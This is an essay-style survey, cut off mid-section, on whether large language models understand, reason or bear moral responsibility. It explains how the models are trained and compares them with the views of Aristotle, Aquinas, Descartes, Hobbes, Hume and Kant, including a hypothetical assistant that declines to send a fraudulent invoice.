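# Whether predictive systems can understand, reason or bear moral responsibility

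## What a predictive system does, and the three questions asked about it

A large language model is a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers first train it to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do "agents", which use a model to search the web, run code or operate other software on someone's behalf. All of these are *predictive systems*, meaning systems whose abilities come mainly from training to predict missing or future data.

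Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system can understand anything, whether it can reason, and whether it could be morally responsible for what it does. Some of the disagreement is about how the systems work, but a good deal of it is about what "understand", "reason" and "morally responsible" mean.

### How a language model produces text

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number. The cuts often don't match units of meaning. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The set of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed; the *Lecture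 Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) put its typical size at around 100,000.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Germany is", most of the probability should fall on "Berlin", with some on "a" and "Bonn" and a tiny amount on "banana". The model computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and a mechanism called attention revises that list using information from the tokens before it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which attention lets the numbers for "it" incorporate information from "class".

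The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the program running it then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has flattened or sharpened them. The program appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses the difference between the distribution a model has learned and any one sample from it, since a bland answer may be due more to a low temperature than to anything the model lacks.

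Training uses the same computation on text whose continuation is already known. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty, the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{correct token})$$

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. If it gave 0.1, the loss is 2.303, about 22 times as much. A model with random initial weights spreads its probability about evenly over all tokens, so with 100,000 tokens its loss starts near 11.5. The program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this across a corpus that often contains trillions of words.

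Reducing the loss one token at a time is the same as making whole training documents more probable, because the probability of a passage is the product of its successive next-token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. If three tokens in a row get probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their joint probability is 0.081, and −ln 0.081 is 2.513, the sum of the three separate losses. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) contains a stronger result. Roughly, if a procedure exists that can tell the model's longer continuations from genuine ones, then there is also a way to lower the model's next-token loss. In that sense, incoherence on the third page of a text is a prediction error that training has not yet removed. But the theorem concerns resemblance to real text, which sceptics about machine understanding are willing to grant.

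### What "just a predictor" leaves out

Predicting text is only the first stage of training, called *pretraining*. This stage produces what Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". If given a question, the engine may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

*Post-training* turns a language model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of prompts with good responses, and then usually on human preferences. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how the preference training works. People rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns from the rankings to give any response a numerical score. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. At this stage, the model is trained on scores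 for text it wrote itself, rather than on predicting the next token in an existing document.

Developers can also replace the human judge with an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches the known answer or whether the code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning on such checks has helped to produce "reasoning models", which write intermediate text, a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. The trace feeds back in as input, so the model can use more computation on a hard problem. Millière and Buckner cite work showing that this lets models solve some many-step problems that a single pass through the network cannot. Whether the trace should be called reasoning is disputed, because people disagree about what counts as inference.

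Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set. Lin warns against picturing a neutral predictor with a removable filter on top, and cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with publicly available weights. Filters in its official app interrupt replies on politically sensitive subjects, but some of the censorship is in the model itself. Outside groups had to retrain the model or edit its weights to remove that part.

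*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as a language model plus a *harness*, ordinary code that composes prompts, calls tools and tracks the state of the work. When the model produces text that requests a search, for example, the harness runs the search and puts the result into the next prompt. Memory often works in a similar way. The weights do not change during use, so what a chatbot "remembers" from last week typically sits in a file, and the surrounding software copies the relevant lines back into the prompt. In an early case that Lin cites, a model with access to public genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The answer to "Can it answer questions about genes?" therefore depends on whether "it" means the model alone or the model with its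 tools.

In one sense, each step in all this is still next-token prediction, as a sceptic can point out. Even a heavily post-trained model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and an agent calls such a model repeatedly. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan as holding that prediction is, as a matter of engineering fact, what a language model does. After reinforcement learning, however, the probabilities no longer simply estimate how a human document would continue. They work more like a rule for choosing outputs that score well, so "prediction" now describes the format of the output.

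### Objective, mechanism and task

The phrase "it predicts the next token" conflates the objective developers trained the system on, the mechanism that training produced in its weights, and the task the system performs for its user. For the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", the objective rewards a high probability for "are". A network could achieve this by identifying "keys" as the subject. It could also follow a cruder rule, agreement with the nearest noun, which works for many English sentences but wrongly gives "is" here. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, and the loss formula does not specify which rule that will be. The task might be correcting a student's homework. To find out which mechanism a given model has, researchers need experiments on its internal states as well as its answers.

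Millière and Buckner call ignoring these differences the *redescription fallacy*. Someone commits it by inferring that because developers pretrained a model to predict tokens, it does nothing else and therefore cannot reason or understand. In their earlier paper, they illustrate the fallacy with a piano. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it would be silly to conclude that it cannot produce harmony. The same reasoning would also show that brains cannot think, since brain activity is a collection of neural firings. In the 2026 paper, they trace the fallacy to forgetting post-training and treating the training objective as a full description of what a system does.

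Grzankowski and colleagues develop the first point by comparing two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds for them, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. People also use it as a lubricant, but as far as the evidence goes, its makers never reworked the basic formula for that purpose. On this view, use alone does not give a thing a new function, but use together with redesign does. Post-training is redesign, so answering questions is a chatbot's function. That seems a fair account of what chatbots are for, but it does not show that they understand anything. Grzankowski and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the models are sensitive to meaning.

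On the second point, Keller and Eisenmann appeal to evolution. Survival and reproduction are very simple objectives, yet they led to territorial defence and social bonds. A simple objective can therefore produce complex mechanisms, but the analogy cannot establish whether next-token prediction has done so in a particular model.

Exposing the fallacy removes only one argument against machine understanding. The piano example shows that hammers and strings can make harmony, not that every arrangement of them does. Millière and Buckner also accept that some of a model's limits can be known before anyone trains it, because mathematicians can prove that a given architecture cannot perform certain computations. An argument that starts from the training objective is worth taking seriously if it adds a reason why nothing trained that way could have the capacity in question. John Searle and Emily Bender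 try to give such a reason in their well-known arguments about symbols and meaning, which the piano example does not answer.

### Thin and rich senses

People could know exactly how a system works and still disagree about whether it understands. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On a certain test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula leaves out air resistance, while the measurements reflect it. Dr Benchmark says LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, because he thinks understanding consists at least partly in getting answers right. Dr Decode says EQUATION does, because its inner workings capture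 how distance depends on time, and he considers a test score only indirect evidence of understanding. The two scientists agree on every fact about both programs but disagree about what "understanding" means.

Dr Benchmark uses "understand" in a *thin* sense, in which understanding something means performing reliably with respect to it. Dr Decode has a *rich* sense in mind, which requires some grasp of why things are as they are. Someone with that grasp can say what would happen if conditions were different. EQUATION gives lunar distances if the Moon's gravity is substituted for the Earth's, while the table has nothing comparable to change. But a pocket calculator can hold the same formula, and many people would require more than that before saying that a system grasps anything. Chen and colleagues describe accounts that also require a causal history connecting the system to the thing understood,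 or conscious experience.

The thin sense need not be crude, either. For 2.5 seconds, a value missing from the table, EQUATION answers 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has no entry. A Dr Benchmark who cares about unfamiliar cases may well switch to the other view.

"Reason" similarly has a thin and a rich sense. A system reasons in the thin sense if it reliably gets from premises to the conclusions that follow from them, over several steps and on new problems. To reason in the rich sense, it must draw the conclusion *because* the premises support it. On demanding accounts, this means the system must in some way take the premises to support the conclusion. Even if a system passed every logic test, it might remain unclear whether it reasons in the rich sense.

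The two senses are further apart for responsibility. A landlord who calls a tenant responsible means that the tenant pays the rent on time, and in this thin sense a system is responsible if it reliably behaves as moral norms require. The rich sense is answerability, which means that others may properly demand the system's reasons and blame or credit it in light of them. Moral philosophers nearly always mean answerability, which also differs from legal liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as Lin reports, a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could bear responsibility of its own. A philosopher who thought chatbots blameworthy could accept that ruling, because it settled only who was legally liable. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that it is hard to see how anyone could blame a mere next-token predictor for biased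 output, and that the standards shift once we regard it as an adviser. They do shift, but we can hold something to a standard without blaming it when it fails, as we do when we expect bathroom scales to be accurate.

A yes to one of the three questions does not imply a yes to the others. An automated theorem prover draws valid conclusions without understanding what its symbols stand for. A four-year-old understands that the stove is hot and can reason about how to reach the biscuit tin, but we do not hold her morally responsible as we would an adult.

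Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) rightly objected in *The Singleton Fallacy* that critics treated understanding as a single thing that language models lacked. They proposed that such models acquire one kind, a structural understanding of language. But the debate is not only about words, because once the disputants agree on a sense of "understanding", whether a system meets it is a question of fact. Lin, for instance, credits current models with "functional" understanding but denies them the human-like kind, citing their lack of a body and of continuous learning. Whether those absences matter depends on what human-like understanding requires, which needs a separate argument.

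### Performance and competence

People observe a system's *performance*, its behaviour on particular occasions, and from it infer the system's *competence*, the underlying capacity. Even someone content with the thin senses has to make this inference, because "reliably" covers cases that no one has tried.

The inference can fail in both directions. A model may score well because its training data included the test questions or near copies of them, or because some superficial pattern happens to correlate with the right answers. Chen and colleagues mention that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. Examiners can assume a good deal about how a law graduate earned such a score and what else she can do, but those assumptions don't automatically apply to a language model. Failures can also mislead, because they may result from how the input is presented rather than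 from a lack of ability. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, GPT-3's tokenizer treated "940" as one token but split "941" into "9" and "41", which partly explains why such models struggled with long sums.

Keller and Eisenmann recount a case that shows how hard it can be to tell the two directions apart. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the subject has to say what that person believes is inside. The older model GPT-3.5 passed. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but the model often still answered that the person believed it held chocolate. That looks like a memorised pattern with no competence behind it. Two years later Pi and colleagues found that many errors of this sort went away when the prompt spelled out what transparency implies,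 which suggests that the model could keep track of a belief but had failed to infer that the person could see the popcorn. The model may therefore be competent about beliefs, but it still has a gap in its competence about transparent bags if it has to be told that people can see through them.

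## What classical philosophers took reason to be

Long before anyone built a computer, philosophers disagreed about whether reliable success amounts to reason. Of Aristotle, Aquinas, Descartes, Hobbes, Hume and Kant, only Descartes proposed a test for machines. We have to work out what the others' accounts of reason imply about a system that predicts well.

### Experience and art

In the *Metaphysics* (fourth century BC), Aristotle describes knowledge as growing out of perception. Perception leaves memories, many memories of the same thing produce experience, and experience can lead to what he calls *art*, the skilled knowledge of a good doctor or builder. For example, someone who has noticed that a treatment helped Callias, Socrates and many others with a certain disease has experience, but art requires judging that the treatment helps everyone of a certain constitution, such as bilious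 people with a burning fever.

A doctor who has mastered the art of medicine knows both that a treatment works and why, while someone with only experience knows just that it works. Aristotle considers the person who knows the cause wiser, and he compares workers who lack that knowledge to fire, which burns without knowing what it does. He doesn't claim that knowing the cause brings more success. He even says that people with experience do better in practice than people with theory alone, because a doctor treats an individual, such as Callias, and not mankind in general.

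A system that merely predicts well is close to having experience in Aristotle's sense. If a program trained on millions of patient records forecast recoveries better than any doctor, Aristotle could accept the result and still deny that the program had art. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, is in the same position. EQUATION is only somewhat closer to art, because its formula covers every fall but doesn't explain why anything falls.

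Language models are harder to classify. Aristotle takes the ability to teach as a sign of knowledge, and a chatbot can explain why a treatment works and answer follow-up questions. But teaching is a good sign in people because most people can't explain what they don't understand, whereas language models learn from text that already contains explanations by knowledgeable people. Aristotle remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that beginners can string together the phrases of a science without yet knowing it, and a sceptic could say the same of a chatbot. A fairer test would be to ask about a case in which the cause leads to an unfamiliar result, such as a patient who lacks the enzyme that activates the drug.

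A language model also differs from the experienced healer because its training data contain much medical theory but it has never treated anyone. Aristotle would expect it to err as a theorist does, by knowing the general truth but misjudging the individual patient.

### Reason and intellect

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked in the *Summa Theologiae* whether reason (*ratio*) is distinct from intellect (*intellectus*). To understand, in the sense of *intellectus*, is simply to grasp a truth, while to reason is to move from one thing understood to another in order to reach a truth. He thought that angels grasp truths at once and do not need to reason, whereas human beings have to proceed step by step.

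Aquinas compares reasoning to movement and understanding to rest. In his account, people start from first principles that they understand without reasoning, for example that a whole is greater than its part, and return to those principles to check what they have found. He concludes that reason and intellect are a single power, since movement and rest don't require separate powers even in ordinary physical things.

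On Aquinas's account, a language model writing out a reasoning trace cannot have *ratio* (reasoning) without *intellectus* (understanding). If the steps neither start from something understood nor end in it, they are not reasoning, even if each follows from the last.

There is a good argument for something like *intellectus*. If every premise needed a proof, and every premise of that proof needed another, no proof could begin. So any reasoner must accept some things without proof, and Aquinas assigns these indemonstrable principles to the intellect. But the argument doesn't show that accepting them takes insight. A person might accept that a whole is greater than its part because of how her brain developed, and a network might output the same sentence because of how training set its weights. A follower of Aquinas would reply that being disposed to affirm a principle is different from seeing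 that it must be true. This distinction is plausible for people, since a pupil who can already recite a theorem may suddenly see why it holds. It is much harder to say what evidence of such insight an observer should look for in a machine.

*Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, takes up the distinction between *intellectus* and *ratio*. It describes *intellectus* as an intuitive grasp of truth that comes before argument and supports it, and *ratio* as the analytical process that leads to a judgement. It says AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think", and in a footnote it allows talk of machines thinking only if that means calculation.

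The Vatican argues that "intelligence" means different things when applied to AI and to humans. AI researchers use the word functionally, for producing suitable responses by whatever means, while human intelligence includes grasping the truth as well as arguing towards it. The Vatican doesn't explicitly say that AI lacks *intellectus*. It also says that human intelligence develops through a body, relationships and a personal history, and that AI has none of these.

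Some of these claims are about present systems, such as the statement that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. But in another footnote, the Vatican holds that even a future general AI that appeared truly intelligent would still be merely functional. On that view, no performance could count as evidence of thought. The claim then depends on the document's doctrine that the intellect's capacity to transcend the material world belongs to the soul. A reader who rejects this doctrine gets a clear account of what a machine might lack, but little reason to believe that every machine must lack it.

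In the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026, from paragraph 97), the Pope concedes that no one knows much about how these systems work. This concession weakens any argument that relies on how the systems compute, but it does not affect the doctrine of the soul.

### Descartes's two tests

In part five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes argued that we could always tell a machine from a human being, even if the machine had a human shape. He accepted that someone could build a machine that uttered words, and even one that cried out when touched in a particular place. But he found it inconceivable that a machine could "give an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", as even the dullest people can. Millière and Buckner open their survey with this passage.

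Descartes's other test is general competence. He thought a machine might do some things better than we do but would fail at others, revealing that it wasn't acting from understanding. He calls reason a "universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a specific arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it practically impossible for a machine to contain enough arrangements for every situation in life.

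Present systems come close to passing Descartes's speech test. Millière and Buckner report that language models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges messages and has to tell machine from person. Descartes's test instead requires apt answers to whatever anyone says, but only by the standard of the dullest human being, and the machine doesn't have to fool anybody. It would be hard to argue that current chatbots fall below that standard in written conversation.

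The results on general competence are more mixed. According to Millière and Buckner, leading models match or exceed human performance on benchmarks in graduate-level science, advanced mathematics, programming and professional exams. A single network can do all of this, which is strong evidence against Descartes's view that each kind of action needs its own mechanism. But those benchmarks don't measure other occasions of life, such as cooking in a stranger's kitchen or calming a frightened child. Millière and Buckner also describe evidence that the models' success is often brittle, and that superficial changes to a task can make performance collapse.

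Descartes said that we could recognize a machine because it would excel at some things and fail oddly at others. But people's abilities are uneven too, and a surgeon who can't program is no less rational for it. A model's failures count against its rationality only if a person with the same abilities wouldn't fail in the same way.

If a system passed both tests completely, Descartes would have been wrong to think that no machine could, and wrong about why. But he would not clearly have to call the machine rational. He believed that reason belongs to an immaterial soul, and he had other arguments for this, which start from his certainty that he was thinking. A modern Cartesian could therefore give up the tests and still believe that reason belongs to an immaterial soul.

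Descartes also relied on language to attribute reason to other people. He points out that people born deaf and mute invent signs to express their thoughts, while magpies and parrots utter words without showing that they think what they are saying. If a mechanism without reason can converse appropriately, then another person's conversation is weaker evidence that they have reason.

A thought experiment published by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981 gives independent grounds for doubting that passing the speech test would prove reason. Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that converses by looking up each reply in a gigantic database of possible exchanges. It would pass the test, but few people would say that it reasons. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally Blockheads, because they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise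 only a limited amount. Block's example shows that it matters how a machine passes, but it doesn't show that language models pass in an equally empty way, so their success is still some evidence that they reason.

### Reason as calculation

Hobbes's view of reason in *Leviathan* (1651) seems to suit machines much better. In the first part, *Of Man*, he writes that someone who reasons does nothing but conceive a total by adding parts, or a remainder by subtracting. He means more than arithmetic, since lawyers, for example, add laws and facts together to find what is right and wrong in people's private actions. He therefore defines reason as "reckoning", which is adding and subtracting the consequences of general names.

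Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz tried to turn the idea into a method. Couturat (2012), in *The Logic of Leibniz*, quotes his hope for a universal writing by which "we could calculate in every sort of matter". People in a dispute would write out their arguments and say "let us calculate", and they would see any error at a glance. In one scheme, from 1679, Leibniz gave numbers to simple concepts and multiplied them to form compound ones. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", which he defines as "rational animal", is

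$$2 \times 3 = 6$$

Leibniz proposed giving each concept a number so that people could check reasoning by arithmetic. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", defined as "rational animal", is their product, 6. In this scheme, "All humans are animals" is true because 6 is divisible by 2, and anyone who can divide can check this without knowing what an animal is.

The idea that validity depends on form is older still. *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI* (Kakas, 2025) traces a line from Aristotle's syllogism through Leibniz and the logicians George Boole and Gottlob Frege to computer science. Kakas gives the example that if all bananas are four-legged and all four-legged things are runners, then all bananas are runners. The conclusion follows even though the first premise is absurd. A machine can apply such a pattern whatever the words mean, so by Hobbes's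 definition an automated theorem prover reasons.

It is unclear whether a good predictor reasons in Hobbes's sense. He used a separate word, *prudence*, for expecting the future to resemble past experience. He says animals have prudence too, and he calls the person with the most of it "the best guesser". Reason, in his account, requires definitions and an orderly method. Hobbes also criticises people who take their conclusions on trust from authors. He compares them to a householder who adds up his bills without checking how anyone arrived at the totals, and says they don't know anything but only believe. Pretraining consists largely of learning to predict what authors wrote, so Hobbes would probably have called its product prudence. The arithmetic inside the network doesn't change this, because it operates on weights and lists of numbers rather than names with settled definitions.

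But a system that predicts may also be able to reckon. If a model writes a proof in which each line follows from definitions and earlier lines, and its answer depends on those lines, Hobbes's definition gives no grounds to deny that it is reasoning. Kakas would disagree, since he thinks that neural networks so far produce only the appearance of intelligence without a mechanism for high-level thought, but he offers little argument for this. His more useful point is that strict logical necessity is the wrong standard for AI, because much good reasoning is *defeasible*, meaning that the reasoner may have to withdraw the conclusion when new information arrives.

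Leibniz also separated prediction from reason. In the *Monadology* (1714), he writes that people act like animals when they merely expect what has happened before, which he thinks accounts for three quarters of what we do. He says most of us expect daylight tomorrow because it has always come, and only the astronomer judges by reason.

### Custom

David Hume held that the astronomer is not so different from the rest of us, because the laws of astronomy also rest on past experience. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he asks what supports our inferences from past to future. Bread has nourished us before, and we expect the next loaf to do the same. Logic alone can't prove that it will, because the idea of bread that stops nourishing people contains no contradiction. An argument from experience can't prove it either, because every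 such argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume concludes that the expectation comes from *custom*, or habit, and not from any argument. When we have often found two things together, we expect one when we meet the other.

If Hume is right, nearly everything people believe about facts, beyond what they perceive or remember, depends on expectations learned from experience. In the *Treatise*, he calls reason "a wonderful and unintelligible instinct in our souls". On this view, a good predictor would be doing most of what people do when they reason about facts. This anticipates the modern theory that the brain is an organ of prediction.

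Hume's account also weakens a common complaint about language models. Millière and Buckner describe sceptics who hold that the models succeed mainly by *interpolation*, which means handling cases sufficiently similar to their training examples. On Hume's account, people do this too, since they expect similar effects from causes that appear similar. The sceptics can still say that people extend their experience further and more reliably, but that would be a difference of degree, which experiments could measure.

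However, Hume offers only limited support for crediting machines with reason. In the *Enquiry*, he says that inferences from experience are effects of custom, "not of reasoning", although elsewhere he calls them reasonings. His account makes people resemble predictive systems partly by giving reason a smaller role in human thought. He also thought some habits were better than others. He lays down rules for judging causes and effects, and says that wise people use general rules to correct their first, careless associations. A model that relied on a word that happened to correlate with the right answer would do badly by his standards.

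Another difficulty is that a language model's experience differs from a person's. The habits Hume describes connect things people have sensed, such as flame and heat. A model that learns from text finds regularities among words, so that "flame" makes "hot" more probable. Hume raises a related problem in his discussion of testimony, where he argues that we trust witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. A model with only reports could learn which of them agree with one another, but it could not compare them with the facts. The difficulty is less severe for an agent that runs code or operates instruments and gets the results back.

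### Judgement and rules

Immanuel Kant denied that habit could amount to a judgement. In the *Prolegomena* (1783), he contrasts two sentences about a stone in the sun. "When the sun shines on the stone, it grows warm" only reports what someone has perceived, perhaps many times. "The sun warms the stone" adds that the sunshine causes the warmth, according to a rule that holds for everybody. Someone could habitually expect the stone to grow warm in the sun without making this causal claim.

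In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant describes the understanding as the faculty of rules, and judgement as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. He also requires thinkers to be able to recognise their thoughts as their own and as connected. In a 1789 letter to Marcus Herz, he imagines lacking this ability, as he supposed animals do, and describes something close to a good predictor. His perceptions might still follow one another in an orderly way by association, and even influence his desires, but he would know nothing through them.

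Whether trained networks have only associations is partly an empirical question. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which models trained only on sentences with the subject right next to the verb still made the two agree when many words separated them. In other work, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, and it made more agreement errors. Something in these networks therefore works like a rule, and their output depends on it.

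Kant would ask whether the system could recognise a rule as a rule, and so treat its own output as a mistake when it breaks that rule. The planets also move according to laws, but they can't recognise their own motion as a mistake. A chatbot can state the rule of subject-verb agreement and use it to correct a sentence, but this does not show whether the stated rule has any connection to the mechanism that produced the verb.

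Most people are in a similar position with their first language, though. English speakers say "big red ball" and not "red big ball", but few can state the rule. If judgement required people to state every rule they followed, much ordinary competence would not count as judgement. It is more reasonable to require that they can recognise a correction as one.

Kant saw that knowing rules isn't enough, because if applying a rule always took another rule, nobody could ever start. He concludes that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach, and he mentions doctors and judges who know many excellent rules but misapply them. Aristotle says something similar about theory without experience. Training on many cases might well give a network such a talent, but for Kant it is a talent for applying rules that the thinker can be aware of, and he would not call it judgement without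 them.

### How the six would classify a good predictor

Hume comes closest to counting a good predictor as a reasoner, at least about matters of fact. Hobbes would call its predictions prudence, and would say it reasoned only if it also calculated from definitions. Descartes would deny that a machine reasoned if it predicted well in some areas and was helpless in others. If it were competent in every area, his only remaining argument would be an appeal to the soul. Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant would deny reason even to a predictor that never failed, if it could only predict. Aristotle would object that it didn't know why its predictions came true, Aquinas that it had no insight into first principles, and Kant that it couldn't recognise the rules it followed.

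Evidence could settle some of these refusals more easily than others. Researchers can test generality by giving a system many unfamiliar tasks. They can look for knowledge of causes by changing the conditions of a problem and examining the system's internal states. They can test whether a system recognises a rule by checking whether the rule it states controls what it does and whether it uses the rule to correct itself. Insight is the hardest to test, because a machine without it might behave exactly like one with it.

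However, none of the six accounts rules out reason in a system merely because it began by learning to predict. Aristotle thought people come to know causes through experience, so on his account a doctor starts by learning what usually happens.

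## What classical philosophers took choice to be

A doctor who has learned what usually happens still has to decide what to do for the patient in front of her. Aristotle, Aquinas, Hume and Kant all asked what deciding involves, and their answers have different implications for machines.

Suppose a company uses a language model that can read staff timesheets and send invoices. A manager tells it to bill a client for forty hours of work that nobody did. It replies that the timesheets show no such work, and it sends nothing. Whether the model chose to decline depends on facts that its reply alone doesn't establish.

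### Voluntary acts

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls an act voluntary if it originates in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. A man carried off by the wind contributes nothing, so he does not act voluntarily. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm acts voluntarily because he moves his own limbs and could refrain, although nobody would throw goods away for its own sake. Aristotle rejects the excuse that pleasant things force us from outside, because then everything anyone does would be forced.

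The particulars include what one is doing, to whom, with what instrument and to what end. Someone who gives a patient a drink to save him, but kills him, acts in ignorance of the particulars. Ignorance of right and wrong is no excuse, and neither is ignorance that people bring on themselves. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for drunken offenders, because they could have avoided getting drunk.

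Aristotle held that children and animals act voluntarily too, so the standard is fairly low. The manager's order did not push the assistant as the wind pushes a man, since a model with different weights might have sent the invoice. It would be different if the model had tried to send it and a separate filter had blocked it. That would resemble a case in his *Eudemian Ethics*, in which one man seizes another's hand and strikes a third man with it. Engineers could check the logs to see whether a filter intervened. They could also test whether the program had registered the particulars by entering forty genuine hours in the timesheets. If it declined exactly as before, it was not responding to the fact that the invoice was false.

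A sceptic could cite Aristotle's remark, in the same work, that people who utter inspired prophecies do think, but that what they say is not up to them. Perhaps the assistant's refusal similarly belongs to the people who wrote its training text. But a god supposedly moves the prophet while he speaks. Training changed the model's weights before the manager typed anything, so in that respect it is more like an upbringing.

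### Deliberation and choice

Choice, or *prohairesis*, is narrower than voluntary action. Children and animals don't choose, and neither do adults who act on the spur of the moment, because choice requires deliberation, or working out what to do by weighing reasons for and against the options. Aristotle thinks people who deliberate take an end for granted and work backwards from it. In the *Metaphysics*, he describes a doctor who reasons that the patient will recover if his body returns to an even state, that warmth will return it to that state, and that rubbing will warm him. The doctor can do this now, so he stops deliberating and begins the treatment.

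Aristotle compares this to analysing a geometrical construction, where the last step discovered is the first to carry out. If a step proves impossible, for example because it needs money that nobody can get, the person gives up the plan. Aristotle also says that people do not deliberate about what they cannot affect, so no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. He adds that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, and that people settle whether something is bread by perception, since if they deliberated about everything they would never stop.

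Choice is therefore "deliberate desire of things in our own power", so we can wish for immortality but can't choose it. The desire matters as much as the deliberation. *Aristotle on Prohairesis* (Liu, 2016) quotes a passage from book six in which Aristotle says that thought by itself moves nothing, and calls choice either desiring intellect or thinking desire. A doctor who has worked out that rubbing would help has not chosen to rub until he wants to do it for that reason.

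Scholars disagree about whether choice, for Aristotle, requires alternatives. Price argues in *Choice and Action in Aristotle* (2016) that an agent chooses an act in preference to other acts, for the sake of a goal. Liu finds that emphasis in the *Eudemian Ethics*, but points out that the *Nicomachean Ethics* allows deliberation about a single available means. On either reading, the assistant's refusal is a choice only if the assistant has an end, such as honest billing, and declines because declining serves that end.

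An experimenter could test whether a program is pursuing an end by changing which actions serve that end. Suppose the company's software will send the invoice automatically unless someone flags it. A program reasoning back from the end of honest billing should now flag the invoice, because refusing no longer prevents the fraud, while a program that has merely learned to refuse such requests will still refuse. Flagging would not prove that the program had deliberated, because its training might have covered this case too. The experimenter would need to try obstacles the program is unlikely to have met. Aristotle remarks that many people can form an opinion about what to do without being able to reach it by reasoning, and a program that passed only the familiar cases might be like them.

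Aristotle thinks that choices reveal character better than actions do, because we judge a man by "what he does it for". Davies (2022), in *Prohairesis, Voluntariness and Virtue*, connects this with a claim that Davies finds only in the *Eudemian Ethics*, that other people can compel us to do bad things but not to choose them. An accountant who sends a false invoice to save her kidnapped child has not shown that she is dishonest. Aristotle concedes that motives are hard to see, so we usually have to judge from actions. The assistant may have declined for the sake of honest accounts or only to protect the company from being caught. To tell which, it would help to see what it does when it has good evidence that nobody will check.

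Aristotle also thinks people are partly responsible for their characters. They become unjust by cheating and self-indulgent by drinking. Afterwards they can't change just by wishing to, but at the beginning they could have acted otherwise. He compares them to someone who can't take back a stone he has thrown, although it was up to him whether to throw it.

The assistant had no comparable beginning. Repeated correction does change a network, unlike Aristotle's stone, which nobody could train to rise by throwing it upwards ten thousand times. In reinforcement learning, a model's own attempts contribute to the change, much as practice does. But the developers decide which attempts to reward, and the weights stay fixed during use, so declining one false invoice does not make the assistant more honest about the next. A child doesn't control her upbringing either, but for years afterwards her own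 actions strengthen or weaken the habits it gave her.

### Instinct and comparison

Thomas Aquinas adopted much of Aristotle's account and asked what makes a judgement about action free. He writes in the first part of the *Summa Theologiae* that a stone falls without judging anything, while a sheep that sees a wolf judges by natural instinct that it must flee. A human being judges by comparing considerations. In practical matters, this reasoning can reach opposite conclusions, so nature doesn't fix the result in advance.

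For Aquinas, preferring one thing to another is not enough for choice. In a later part of the *Summa*, he says that a sheep eats one grass and refuses another because its appetite inclines it to the first, just as fire rises. He also considers a hound that follows a stag to a crossroads, finds no scent on two of the roads and takes the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by exclusion. He answers that an arrow flies straight because of the archer's reason, not its own. Clocks and other machines likewise show the reason of their makers, and the hound shows God's. He adds that all members of a species always act the same way, which he takes as a sign that animals don't reason.

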